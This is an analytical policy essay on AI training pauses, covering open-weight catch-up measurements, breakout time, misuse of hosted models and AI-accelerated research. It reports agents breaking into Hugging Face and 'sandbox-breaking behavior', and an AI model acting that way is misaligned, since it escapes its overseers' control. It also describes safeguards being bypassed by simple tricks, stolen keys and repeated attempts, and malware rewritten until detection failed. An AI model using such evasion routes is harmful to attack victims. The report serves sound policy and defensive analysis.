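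In August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, for which they trained the company's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The trained model was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. This suggests that further training can't make every model dangerous. But the finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, so the company had some interest in a reassuring answer. The finding also reflects only what one team could do with the methods of 2025, and anyone who has downloaded the model can apply later methods to it.

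Better software around a model can improve its performance without changing its weights. In UK AISI's figures for a standard programming test, the best outside software in late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent over that of the strongest model in a basic setup. On that test, a new generation of models in the basic setup had typically scored lower than the previous generation with the best software. The gap had narrowed by late 2025, though AISI couldn't tell whether the software had stopped helping or the test had become too easy.

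A model can also do more if it has longer to work. The institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens in its hacking tests to keep the results comparable, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that without the limit, models would succeed too often for the institute to calculate reliably how long a task they can handle. So a model that seems just short of dangerous in a capped test might be dangerous if somebody let it run for a week.

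According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Much of that growth presumably comes from new weights, and a pause on training would stop that part, so the figure can't serve as a forecast for a frozen model.

People may also get better at using a model. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were getting less from the models than they could have. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 did poorly on badly written questions, which users can learn to avoid. When Yu and colleagues ran their agent without a person, it found more weaknesses than the average unassisted participant but never got into the internal network. Most people using the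 same model did get in. A test of a model on its own can therefore miss much of what a skilled person could do with it.

These gains respond to different restrictions, and some restrictions would not reach a stolen or published copy.

| Source of improvement | What could slow it during a pause | Effect on a copy outside the developer's control |
|---|---|---|
| Further training for a particular skill | Rules that cover post-training as well as large runs | Small, unless inspectors find the chips |
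| Better software around the model | Limits on publishing such software | Partial, since anything already public stays available |
| More inference for each task | Limits on chips | Large, unless the owner has hidden chips |
| More skilful users | Restricting who may use the model | Almost none |

A training-only moratorium would impose none of these restrictions. The monthly harm *h* in the earlier formula for exposure to existing AI could then rise during the pause instead of staying constant. If it grew by 3 percent a month, it would almost triple in three years. Defenders also improve, and *h* would fall if they reduced the harm faster than attackers increased it. None of these experiments tests better-equipped attackers against better-equipped defenders over several years, so they can't show whether *h* is more likely to rise or fall.

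A government that pauses training should therefore keep retesting the strongest frozen models with their safeguards removed, using the newest tools, plenty of inference compute and skilled testers. If a model crosses the danger threshold, it needs the controls of a late pause from then on. For weights that are already public, retesting can only give defenders a warning.

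## Measurements of how fast open models and non-participants catch up

How long a pause can keep others from gaining a dangerous ability depends on how far behind the developers outside the pause are, including companies that publish their weights and countries that haven't joined. Several groups measured this gap in 2026. The gap for open-weight models is mostly the same as the gap for Chinese models, because nearly all of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Those companies also keep some models closed, but these don't seem to be stronger. In data that Epoch AI published in May, Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Alibaba offers only as an online service, scored slightly below Kimi K2.6, whose weights Moonshot had published.

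### Turning test scores into months

To estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones, testers usually give an open model and many closed ones the same tasks, find the earliest closed model that did about as well, and count the months between the two release dates. An open model from June that matches a closed model from February is four months behind.

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. On this scale, the best open models of early 2026 were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the gap at three months. The scores are rough, however. Kimi K2.6 scored about 152, with a margin of error from 148 to 159, and that range includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

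The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, borrows a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the model's chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. By this measure, CAISI found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2, released in June, with GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a lag of about six months.

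The lowest estimate of GLM-5.2's lag is 3.4 months. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated it in *How far behind is open-source AI?* using index data from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests probably explains most of the disagreement. Developers can tune a model for well-known tests, and published questions can end up in training data by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. GLM-5.2 likewise nearly matched GPT-5.5 on a public set of problems from the Stanford Math Tournament (98 percent to 99) but scored far lower on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language (42 percent to 78). DeepSeek's own figures, from tests it chose itself, implied a lag of two months, while CAISI found eight.

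The private tests are probably the better guide for planning a pause, because a rival that wants to speed up AI research or attack a new target needs abilities that carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. An open model that is four months behind on the day it comes out will be seven months behind three months later if no better open model has been published. Measuring only on release days therefore gives a shorter lag than averaging over the whole year. *How far behind are open models* deals with this by recording each gap on the day an open model closes it.

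Converting points into months adds uncertainty. Epoch AI compares its 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart, so its average lag of four months may be low. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

### When open models matched the restricted ones

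Hacking was the main reason for restricting closed models in 2026. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, estimated that open models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and several cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. The open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and one from almost seven months earlier on the ranges. The ranges are closer to a real attack, but AISI trusts them less because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

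At that point, open models were still well short of Mythos Preview. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The agencies also gave each model 41 known flaws in a part of the Chrome browser. The best models ran code of their own choosing in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. Still, Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that on another set of long attack scenarios, every publicly tested model had scored zero as recently as the end of 2025.

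Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete attacks on software by itself, as Mythos Preview can, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers also found a large improvement. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the 13 attack scenarios set by the firm Irregular at least once. That was the best result for an open model in Irregular's tests, though the leading closed models did better.

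It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 fully matched Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August would be January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

By November, an open model had matched one of the two models that the American government withdrew in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger defences. Neither completed AISI's hardest range. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about five months after Mythos 5 came out. If Fasano and colleagues are right about GLM-5.3, that model took about as long to match Mythos Preview.

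| Source | Open model | What the tests covered | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best since January | General ability | 4 |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | 8 |
| yaroslavvb, June | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 3.4 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | All fields; hacking alone | 6; 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks; ranges | 4; 7 |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |
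| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | New ranges | 4–5, from the release dates |

A pause that began now could therefore no longer keep the hacking abilities of this spring's restricted models private. So far, the consequences have been serious but not catastrophic. In October, Lambert reconsidered his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). A wave of critical software vulnerabilities had since made him nervous, but he largely stood by the claim.

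In the same month, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could work out attacks on Firefox from fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users, for about $1,000 per attack. Disabling essential services across a country normally takes more than one such flaw, so these models may still fall short of the danger line used here. A few months is also a short time for criminals to learn a new tool.

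### Why a pause cannot recall published weights

CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 shows how little control a developer has over a model after publishing its weights. The agency downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service.

A government could order hosting sites to delete an open model's files and forbid cloud companies to run it. The model would be harder to find and to use at scale, but people would still have copies on private drives, and nobody has a list of those people. Limits on chips might not help much either. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At two bytes each, they take up 640 gigabytes, about half the memory of the 16 H100 chips that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring.

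A late pause can still prevent the next dangerous model's weights from being published. Chinese developers have recently offered new models online before publishing the weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security firms tested the model, and Moonshot planned an 11-day gap for Kimi K3. If China joined a pause during such a gap, it could order the developer to keep the weights private. If negotiations took a few weeks longer, the weights could be published first, and no later pause could recall them.

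### The case for publishing weights

AISI points out that open weights let users run a model without sending their data to anyone, adapt it to their own needs and rely on it not to change or disappear. Open weights also let researchers study a model's internals, which some safety work requires.

Supporters also argue that defenders need open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into the company in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can help stop millions of others. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a criminal group can change its methods in a week, while a hospital needs longer.

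A late pause would strengthen both sides of this argument. If developers withdrew their most dangerous closed models, published models might be the best that many defenders could still use. They would also be the best that most attackers could use, and the attackers would face no monitoring. Delangue's argument, like others about helping defenders, is more plausible for software flaws than for biological weapons.

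### From a lag to a catch-up time

The newer measurements, which mostly range from four to eight months, fit Scher and colleagues' 2025 estimate of about six months for a Chinese company to catch up with a paused United States. But the measurements show how far behind a rival is while everyone is moving, and the rival's speed could change once the leader stops. A simple way to convert one into the other is

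catch-up time = lag × (leader's recent speed ÷ rival's speed after the pause begins).

A rival that has stayed six months behind the leader has been moving at the same speed, so if it keeps that speed, it needs six months to catch up after the leader pauses. It might well slow down, because a paused leader stops producing new ideas to borrow, and rivals can no longer distil its models if it withdraws them. Gan assumes that a six-month gap would take 12 months to close, which amounts to halving the rival's speed.

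The distribution of chips gives some reason to expect a slowdown. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Suppose training runs differed by the same factor of seven. China should then be about 22 months behind if the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, and about 10 months behind if it fell tenfold. The measured lag is shorter than either, so Chinese developers may be getting substantial help from American ideas and models. They may also use more of their computing power for training and less for serving customers, in which case a pause would slow them less.

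The leader is also improving faster. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 159 in April 2026, or about one point a month. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, which is about two points a month. If rivals are still improving at the old rate, they need about two months to match one month of the leader's progress. There is little sign so far that they are falling further behind. In December, AISI found that the gap in hacking ability was roughly unchanged.

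| Measured lag | Rival keeps the leader's recent speed | Rival moves at half that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 16 months |

These figures mostly compare models that the public can use. If the leader pauses with an unreleased model three months ahead of its products, a rival at full speed needs three more months to match it. But the rival may also have unreleased models, which would shorten that time.

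### Who could continue under each pause

A company pausing alone has the least time before rivals catch up, because its closest rivals are other American companies. In Epoch AI's data for April, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about three points of one another, which is less than the margin of error, so a company in that position might have no lead at all.

If the whole United States paused, Chinese companies would be most likely to catch up. They would have far fewer chips, but they already have large research teams and models only months behind American ones.

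A joint American and Chinese pause would stop nearly everyone now close to the frontier. The roughly 18 percent of computing power outside the two countries is spread over many others, and some of it probably belongs to American companies that the pause would bind anyway. Developers elsewhere could still start from published weights, which would save them most of the cost of pretraining. This is one reason Scher and colleagues thought such an agreement might hold for only a couple of years without enforcement in other countries.

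| Who pauses | Who could continue | What they would start with | Rough time to match the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American company | Other American companies | Models about as good, and plenty of chips | Weeks to a few months |
| The United States | Mainly Chinese companies | Models 4 to 8 months behind | 4 to 16 months |
| The United States and China | Developers elsewhere, secret projects | Published weights and scattered chips | Perhaps a couple of years |
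| Nearly every country | Secret projects, criminal groups | Published weights and hidden chips | Probably years, if chip limits hold |

Only the second row is based directly on measurements. Nobody has measured how fast a country with few chips could advance from published weights, partly because no such country has yet had a strong reason to try.

### Breakout time

Even a global pause has to account for cheating. In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a party would take to pass the limit an agreement protects once it starts breaking the agreement. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb, so that other governments would have time to notice a violation and respond. An AI agreement built on the same principle would stop development far enough below the dangerous level that even a skilled and well-funded cheater would need a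 long time to reach it.

A better AI model can help build its successor, whereas enriching one kilogram of uranium doesn't make the next easier to enrich. The last stage of progress toward a dangerous model may therefore go faster than the stage before it. A pause that permits stronger models has to make up for this with stricter limits on chips. If somebody leaks a more efficient training method or publishes a stronger model, the permitted number of chips has to fall again.

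Some advocates want a breakout time of at least two to three years because they fear that an estimate of three years could turn out to be one year, not because they think governments need that long to respond. The measured gaps suggest this would be hard to achieve. If an agreement permitted models as good as today's best open ones and treated today's closed frontier as dangerous, a cheater would have to close a gap that ordinary competitors have recently been closing in about six months. To make that take two to three years, the agreement would have to slow the cheater to between a quarter and a sixth of normal speed.

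A secret project with a few hidden chips might well be that slow. A government that withdrew openly and kept its data centres would be much faster, so most of the protection would have to come from limits on how many chips each country may hold. Breakout time is zero for any dangerous ability that an available model already has.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about slowing down

In mid-2026, Anthropic said that an effective slowdown in AI development would probably be good, but that one which merely let the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". OpenAI said that countries should eventually be able to slow frontier development through an international organisation when necessary. It added that commercial and national competition is hard to escape.

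The measurements support Anthropic's worry about a company pausing alone, which could lose its lead within weeks. They also suggest that the companies catching up take fewer precautions against misuse. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 never refused to help build an attack on software, although it refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose. But both American companies would lose money by pausing alone, so they have an interest in emphasising the dangers.

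Anthropic's argument is also much weaker against an early pause. If a careless developer catches up with a leader that stopped well short of danger, both have harmless models, and the leader can start again. The careless developer becomes a threat only if it goes on to build a dangerous model, which takes longer the earlier the pause began.

### Why a growing lead does not make up for waiting

Suppose the leader is 12 months away from building a dangerous model and a rival is six months behind the leader. If the leader stops now, the rival is still 18 months away from building one. If the leader stops only after building a dangerous model, and the rival has kept up, the rival is only six months away.

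Waiting might also increase the lead if AI speeds up the leader's research. For example, if the leader covers 12 months' worth of development while the rival covers only eight, the lead grows from six months to ten. But the rival's distance from danger still falls from 18 months to ten, and any progress the rival makes reduces that distance, however far ahead the leader moves.

| When the leader stops | Lead | Rival's distance from danger | Time to danger at half speed |
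|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months before the line | 6 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| At the line, if the rival kept up | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| At the line, if the rival fell behind | 10 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 3 months past the line, if the rival kept up | 6 months | 3 months | 6 months |

A leader's lead over its rivals determines how long it can pause without being overtaken. Judged by that lead, a late pause can be better than an early one, worse or the same, and the measurements from 2026 aren't enough to tell which. But a government that mainly wants to keep dangerous models out of other hands should look at how far its rivals are from building them, and that distance shrinks for as long as the rivals keep developing models.

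## Misuse of models that stay in service during a training pause

A rival developer needs months to match a paused model, but if a moratorium covers only training, anyone can open an account and use the original. How people use current commercial models is the best evidence of what they would do with it. That evidence is imperfect because developers kept releasing stronger models throughout 2025 and 2026, so nobody has yet observed how misuse develops when the models stay the same.

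### What people did with the models on sale

In September, Anthropic described operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They involved hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation, and some were tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The table lists five of the hacking cases.

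| Who | What they used Claude for | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking espionage group | Most stages of its operations, from phishing to sorting stolen data | More than 20 organisations targeted; over 300,000 identity records taken from a North African authority |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searching security products and network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock | About 50 organisations targeted; more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month |
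| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters | Breaking into companies and extracting data for extortion | Over a terabyte taken from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
| One French-speaking activist | Writing an exploit and managing a team of agents | About 140,000 records taken, including people's political opinions |
| Russian-speaking criminals | Attacking about 30 AI companies in four days | One company's AI access keys stolen |

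AI did much of the work. One ShinyHunters affiliate used agents for nearly all of an operation that copied login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. The Russian group's agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer did.

These were serious crimes, but none came close to a catastrophe. Apart from one case of distillation, they all involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or the Mythos class, so they give a fair idea of the misuse that would continue under an early pause. In a late pause, similar people would try to use stronger models, and the developer's safeguards would be the main obstacle.

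### How common misuse is, and how much harm it does

Anthropic chose those cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how common misuse is. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample included only accounts with enough detail to classify. The share of users they scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second. Most users used Claude to prepare attacks. While 69 percent built tools such as malware, only 6.5 percent used it to move between machines inside a network.

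Guru and colleagues say that better detection may explain part of the increase. Better models probably explain part of it too, and a training pause would stop that part.

Publicly reported attacks show a similar rise. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online database, lists 80 attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out at least part of the attack by itself in 16 percent of the 2025 cases and 45 percent of the 2026 cases. But such a list also grows when journalists and security firms look more closely for attacks, and only 57 of its 289 entries since 2023 have reports from two or more independent publishers.

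Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But three months is a short time, and a poll of individuals would miss many attacks on companies and governments, which were the main targets in Anthropic's cases.

In their public assessments, governments mostly test what models could do rather than count what people did with them. The American agencies' September advisory is an exception, but it concerns copying, not attacks. Case numbers therefore depend heavily on developers, and each developer sees only its own service. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four ways the company finds misuse: detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. The figures are a minimum because they omit criminals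 who escape all four.

### The defences around a hosted model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can defend it in five ways:

- **User checks** keep out people in certain countries or without a verified identity.
- **Refusals** come from the model itself, which the developer has trained to turn down harmful requests.
- **Classifiers** are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones.
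- **Monitoring** looks for suspicious patterns across many requests, including ones that seem harmless individually.
- **Account bans** cut off users whom the other defences have exposed.

Claude Fable 5 uses a variation on the third, in which its safeguards pass certain flagged requests to a weaker model. A customer with an innocent question still gets an answer, so Anthropic can flag more requests than it could if each mistake meant a refusal. The weaker model still needs its own safeguards, because the criminals in Anthropic's September cases did all their hacking with models weaker than Fable. Anthropic also runs a verification programme that lets security professionals keep using its models for work that looks like an attack, which they often need help with.

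Strict safeguards drive away a developer's customers. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests than the earlier version, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. If Anthropic is right, more than half of the requests that the earlier version blocked in those tests were harmless. But the company also earns more when it blocks less, and that incentive would remain during a training pause.

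### How well the defences hold

Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models in the 39 weeks covered by its September report. This is mildly encouraging, but customers could use Fable 5 for only about nine of those weeks, and criminals could use less heavily guarded models instead. Researchers at Amazon also found a way around some of Fable's safeguards within days of its launch.

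A safeguard that blocks most single attempts can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* put skilled attackers' success rate at about half when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have only a 7 percent chance. Banning an account after three failed attempts would then cut the attacker's overall chance to 19 percent, but only if the attacker couldn't open another account.

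User checks are therefore essential, but they may be the weakest layer of defense. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, rotating them so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. The criminals who attacked 30 AI companies switched to their victim's keys as soon as they had them. Identity checks don't help against stolen keys, because the requests appear to come from a customer the developer has already approved.

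Bans can also come too late. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the intruders went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban the following week would protect only later victims. Blocking a request immediately is more useful against such fast attacks, and Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic now does this on its most capable models.

Even immediate blocking can miss an attack made up of ordinary-looking steps. The users behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 got the highest possible risk score, although dozens of medium-risk users had each used about as many techniques. The difference was the software they had built around Claude, which linked the steps of an attack with little human involvement. Anthropic is developing ways to detect this kind of coordination.

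Taking the strongest models off public sale would help, but criminals already try to gain access to restricted ones. The group that attacked 30 AI companies was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and all failed. Anthropic says others have targeted model evaluators and trusted-access programmes. If a late pause left a dangerous model only with approved defenders and researchers, those users would need much better security than ordinary customers have.

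### Why exposure can grow while the models stay the same

More people would use the frozen models as a pause went on. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October that near-daily AI use had more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of performance was falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology. If the proportion of users with bad intentions stayed constant, doubling the number of users would double the number of misusers. A pause would slow the fall in prices somewhat, because part of the fall comes from newly trained small models that match older large ones.

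The tools around the models would also improve during a pause, since a rule about training runs wouldn't cover them. Ten months after it disclosed the espionage campaign, Anthropic found every class of attacker it had investigated working the same way. Free programs such as PentAGI now provide much of what the spies had to build.

A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. The first figure combines chip sales with an index of how well the chips run models, as Li explains in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The remaining factor of about 1.8 arises because newer chips run agents better than their arithmetic speed suggests.

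In three years, capacity would grow 18-fold at a rate of 2.6-fold a year, and 97-fold at 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI expects the faster rate to slow, and companies might order fewer chips if they had no new models to train. But a moratorium would free the chips developers now use for training, so a company that had been using half its chips that way could double its capacity to serve customers almost immediately.

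Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. Most of those agents would do legitimate work, so this capacity limits how much misuse is possible but doesn't predict how much will occur. Safeguards would still have to keep improving to hold the harm steady. If one malicious task in 1,000 gets through, and the number of malicious tasks grows from one million to 18 million a year, the number that succeed would rise from 1,000 to 18,000 a year. Keeping it at 1,000 would require the safeguards' failure rate to fall eighteenfold.

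This growth would mean more fraud, theft and spying whether the pause came early or late. In a late pause, it would also mean more attempts to cause a catastrophe, which would raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

### Using existing models for AI research

A training-only moratorium would also leave developers' own staff free to keep using the strongest models to find better ways of building AI. The most detailed evidence on how much this matters is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

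METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up, so capping the size of training runs might leave much of the extra speed in place.

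Outsiders can't check all of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work. AI was not yet independently making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though some researchers saw signs that it soon might.

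Other evidence supports this. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) concluded from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and his calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as it was then.

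Faster research would shorten the time that a cap on training keeps dangerous models out of reach. The table uses the earlier example of a developer limited to 10^24 operations who tries to match a model trained with 10^26. It applies METR's range to the threefold annual fall in the computation needed.

| Pace of research | Annual fall in computation needed | Years to match the model |
|---|---|---|
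| Earlier pace | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 1.2 times (METR's estimate without AI's share) | 3.7-fold | 3.5 |
| 1.3 times (low) | 4.2-fold | 3.2 |
| 2 times (central) | 9-fold | 2.1 |
| 3 times (high) | 27-fold | 1.4 |

On these figures, letting researchers keep using AI would shorten the protection from 3.5 years to 2.1. The effect is probably smaller than the table shows, because METR measured the overall improvement of Anthropic's models rather than training efficiency alone. Researchers would also be unable to run the large experiments that test whether an idea works at scale, but they would have many more chips for running agents, which could offset some of that loss.

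The research would also accumulate during the moratorium, as Forethought worries chips would, and developers could use it once the moratorium ended. After two years of ninefold annual efficiency gains, the first large training run would achieve as much as a pre-pause run with 81 times the computation. Developers would then jump well past the old frontier without having tested the models in between.

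Inspectors would struggle to prevent the use of deployed models for AI research by monitoring chips. Scher and colleagues would begin by checking whether chips are being used for inference or training, but an agent designing a new training method and one building a shopping website both run on inference. Their draft treaty therefore relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce its separate restrictions on research.

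A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would go much further by forbidding anyone to possess a system that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, or to deploy one even internally. Del Schlangen, a critic writing in Reason, points out that the sponsors say today's models can automate such research, so the bill would outlaw models already in use. The bill would close the research gap, but it would no longer be a training-only moratorium. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research is a far milder restriction.

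It may also be hard to tell when existing models become capable enough for this to matter. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the acceleration study that Anthropic had passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic announced that it had met that threshold a few days after METR published, almost four months after the July models. A government that waited for such an announcement could start a pause months later than it intended.

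### Whether defenders gain from a fixed threat

Supporters of a late pause can reply that time favours defenders once the models stop improving. Defenders can use the same model as the attackers to find flaws and fix them first. In a race, they have to start searching again with each new model, because it may find flaws that the last one missed.

This works best for known flaws in software its makers still update. After Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos (Emberson 2026, *Disclosed CVEs*).

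Suppose a frozen model can find 1,000 serious flaws in a set of programs, and defenders fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each month. About 280 would be left after a year and about 23 after three years. If programmers added 20 new flaws a month, the total would level off at 200. But defenders could lower that number by using the model to check new code before release, when attackers usually can't see it.

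Safeguards on the model could improve too. Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a filter against the method Amazon's researchers found. Each fix would stay useful longer during a pause, because no new model would arrive with different weaknesses. Scher and colleagues' treaty would not require approval for training runs below 10^22 operations, so developers should still be free to train new classifiers.

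A fix protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox demonstrated. Browsers update themselves within days or weeks, but many factory controllers, medical devices and old routers go years without an update, and some no longer get updates from their makers. A pause would protect these systems only if their owners used it to replace them or disconnect them from the internet.

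Many attacks need no software flaw. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen passwords, keys or tokens, and some with a phone call that tricked an employee. Better login systems would help, and a pause would give companies time to install them. But a list of known malware would be of little use against the Russian group, whose agents could change the malware faster than defenders updated the list, even if the model's weights stayed the same.

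Biological attacks are the hardest case because the human body can't be updated like software. Scientists need at least months to develop and distribute a vaccine after they identify a new pathogen, and an attacker could choose a pathogen for which no vaccine exists. Defences such as cleaner indoor air, stocks of protective masks and checks on synthetic DNA orders work against many pathogens. A pause would give governments time to expand these defences. The work is slow, but most of it doesn't need a more capable model.

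Misuse is easier to block in biology than in software in one respect, because far fewer people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens and a developer could refuse nearly everyone else. Defenders and attackers make many of the same requests about software, so blocking those requests harms both. Existing refusals are too weak to restrict help with pathogens this way, judging by how easily most novices got past them in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. A government that chose a training-only moratorium could leave strong models on sale for software work and require developers to limit help with dangerous pathogens to verified researchers, though some biologists would lose a useful tool.

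## Proposals to delete dangerous models

A government that began a pause late could order developers to delete their most dangerous models instead of guarding them for years. Nobody could then steal or misuse those models. Deletion would make a late pause similar to an early one, except that people would still know how to build the deleted models.

### What deletion would have to cover

A developer that deleted only the main weights file could still recover the model in several ways. Developers save checkpoints throughout training so that a hardware failure doesn't ruin the run, and one from near the end may be almost as capable as the finished model. Engineers also make backups, versions with different post-training, and compressed copies that are cheaper to run. A compressed copy of a trillion-weight model, at half a byte per weight, takes up only 500 gigabytes.

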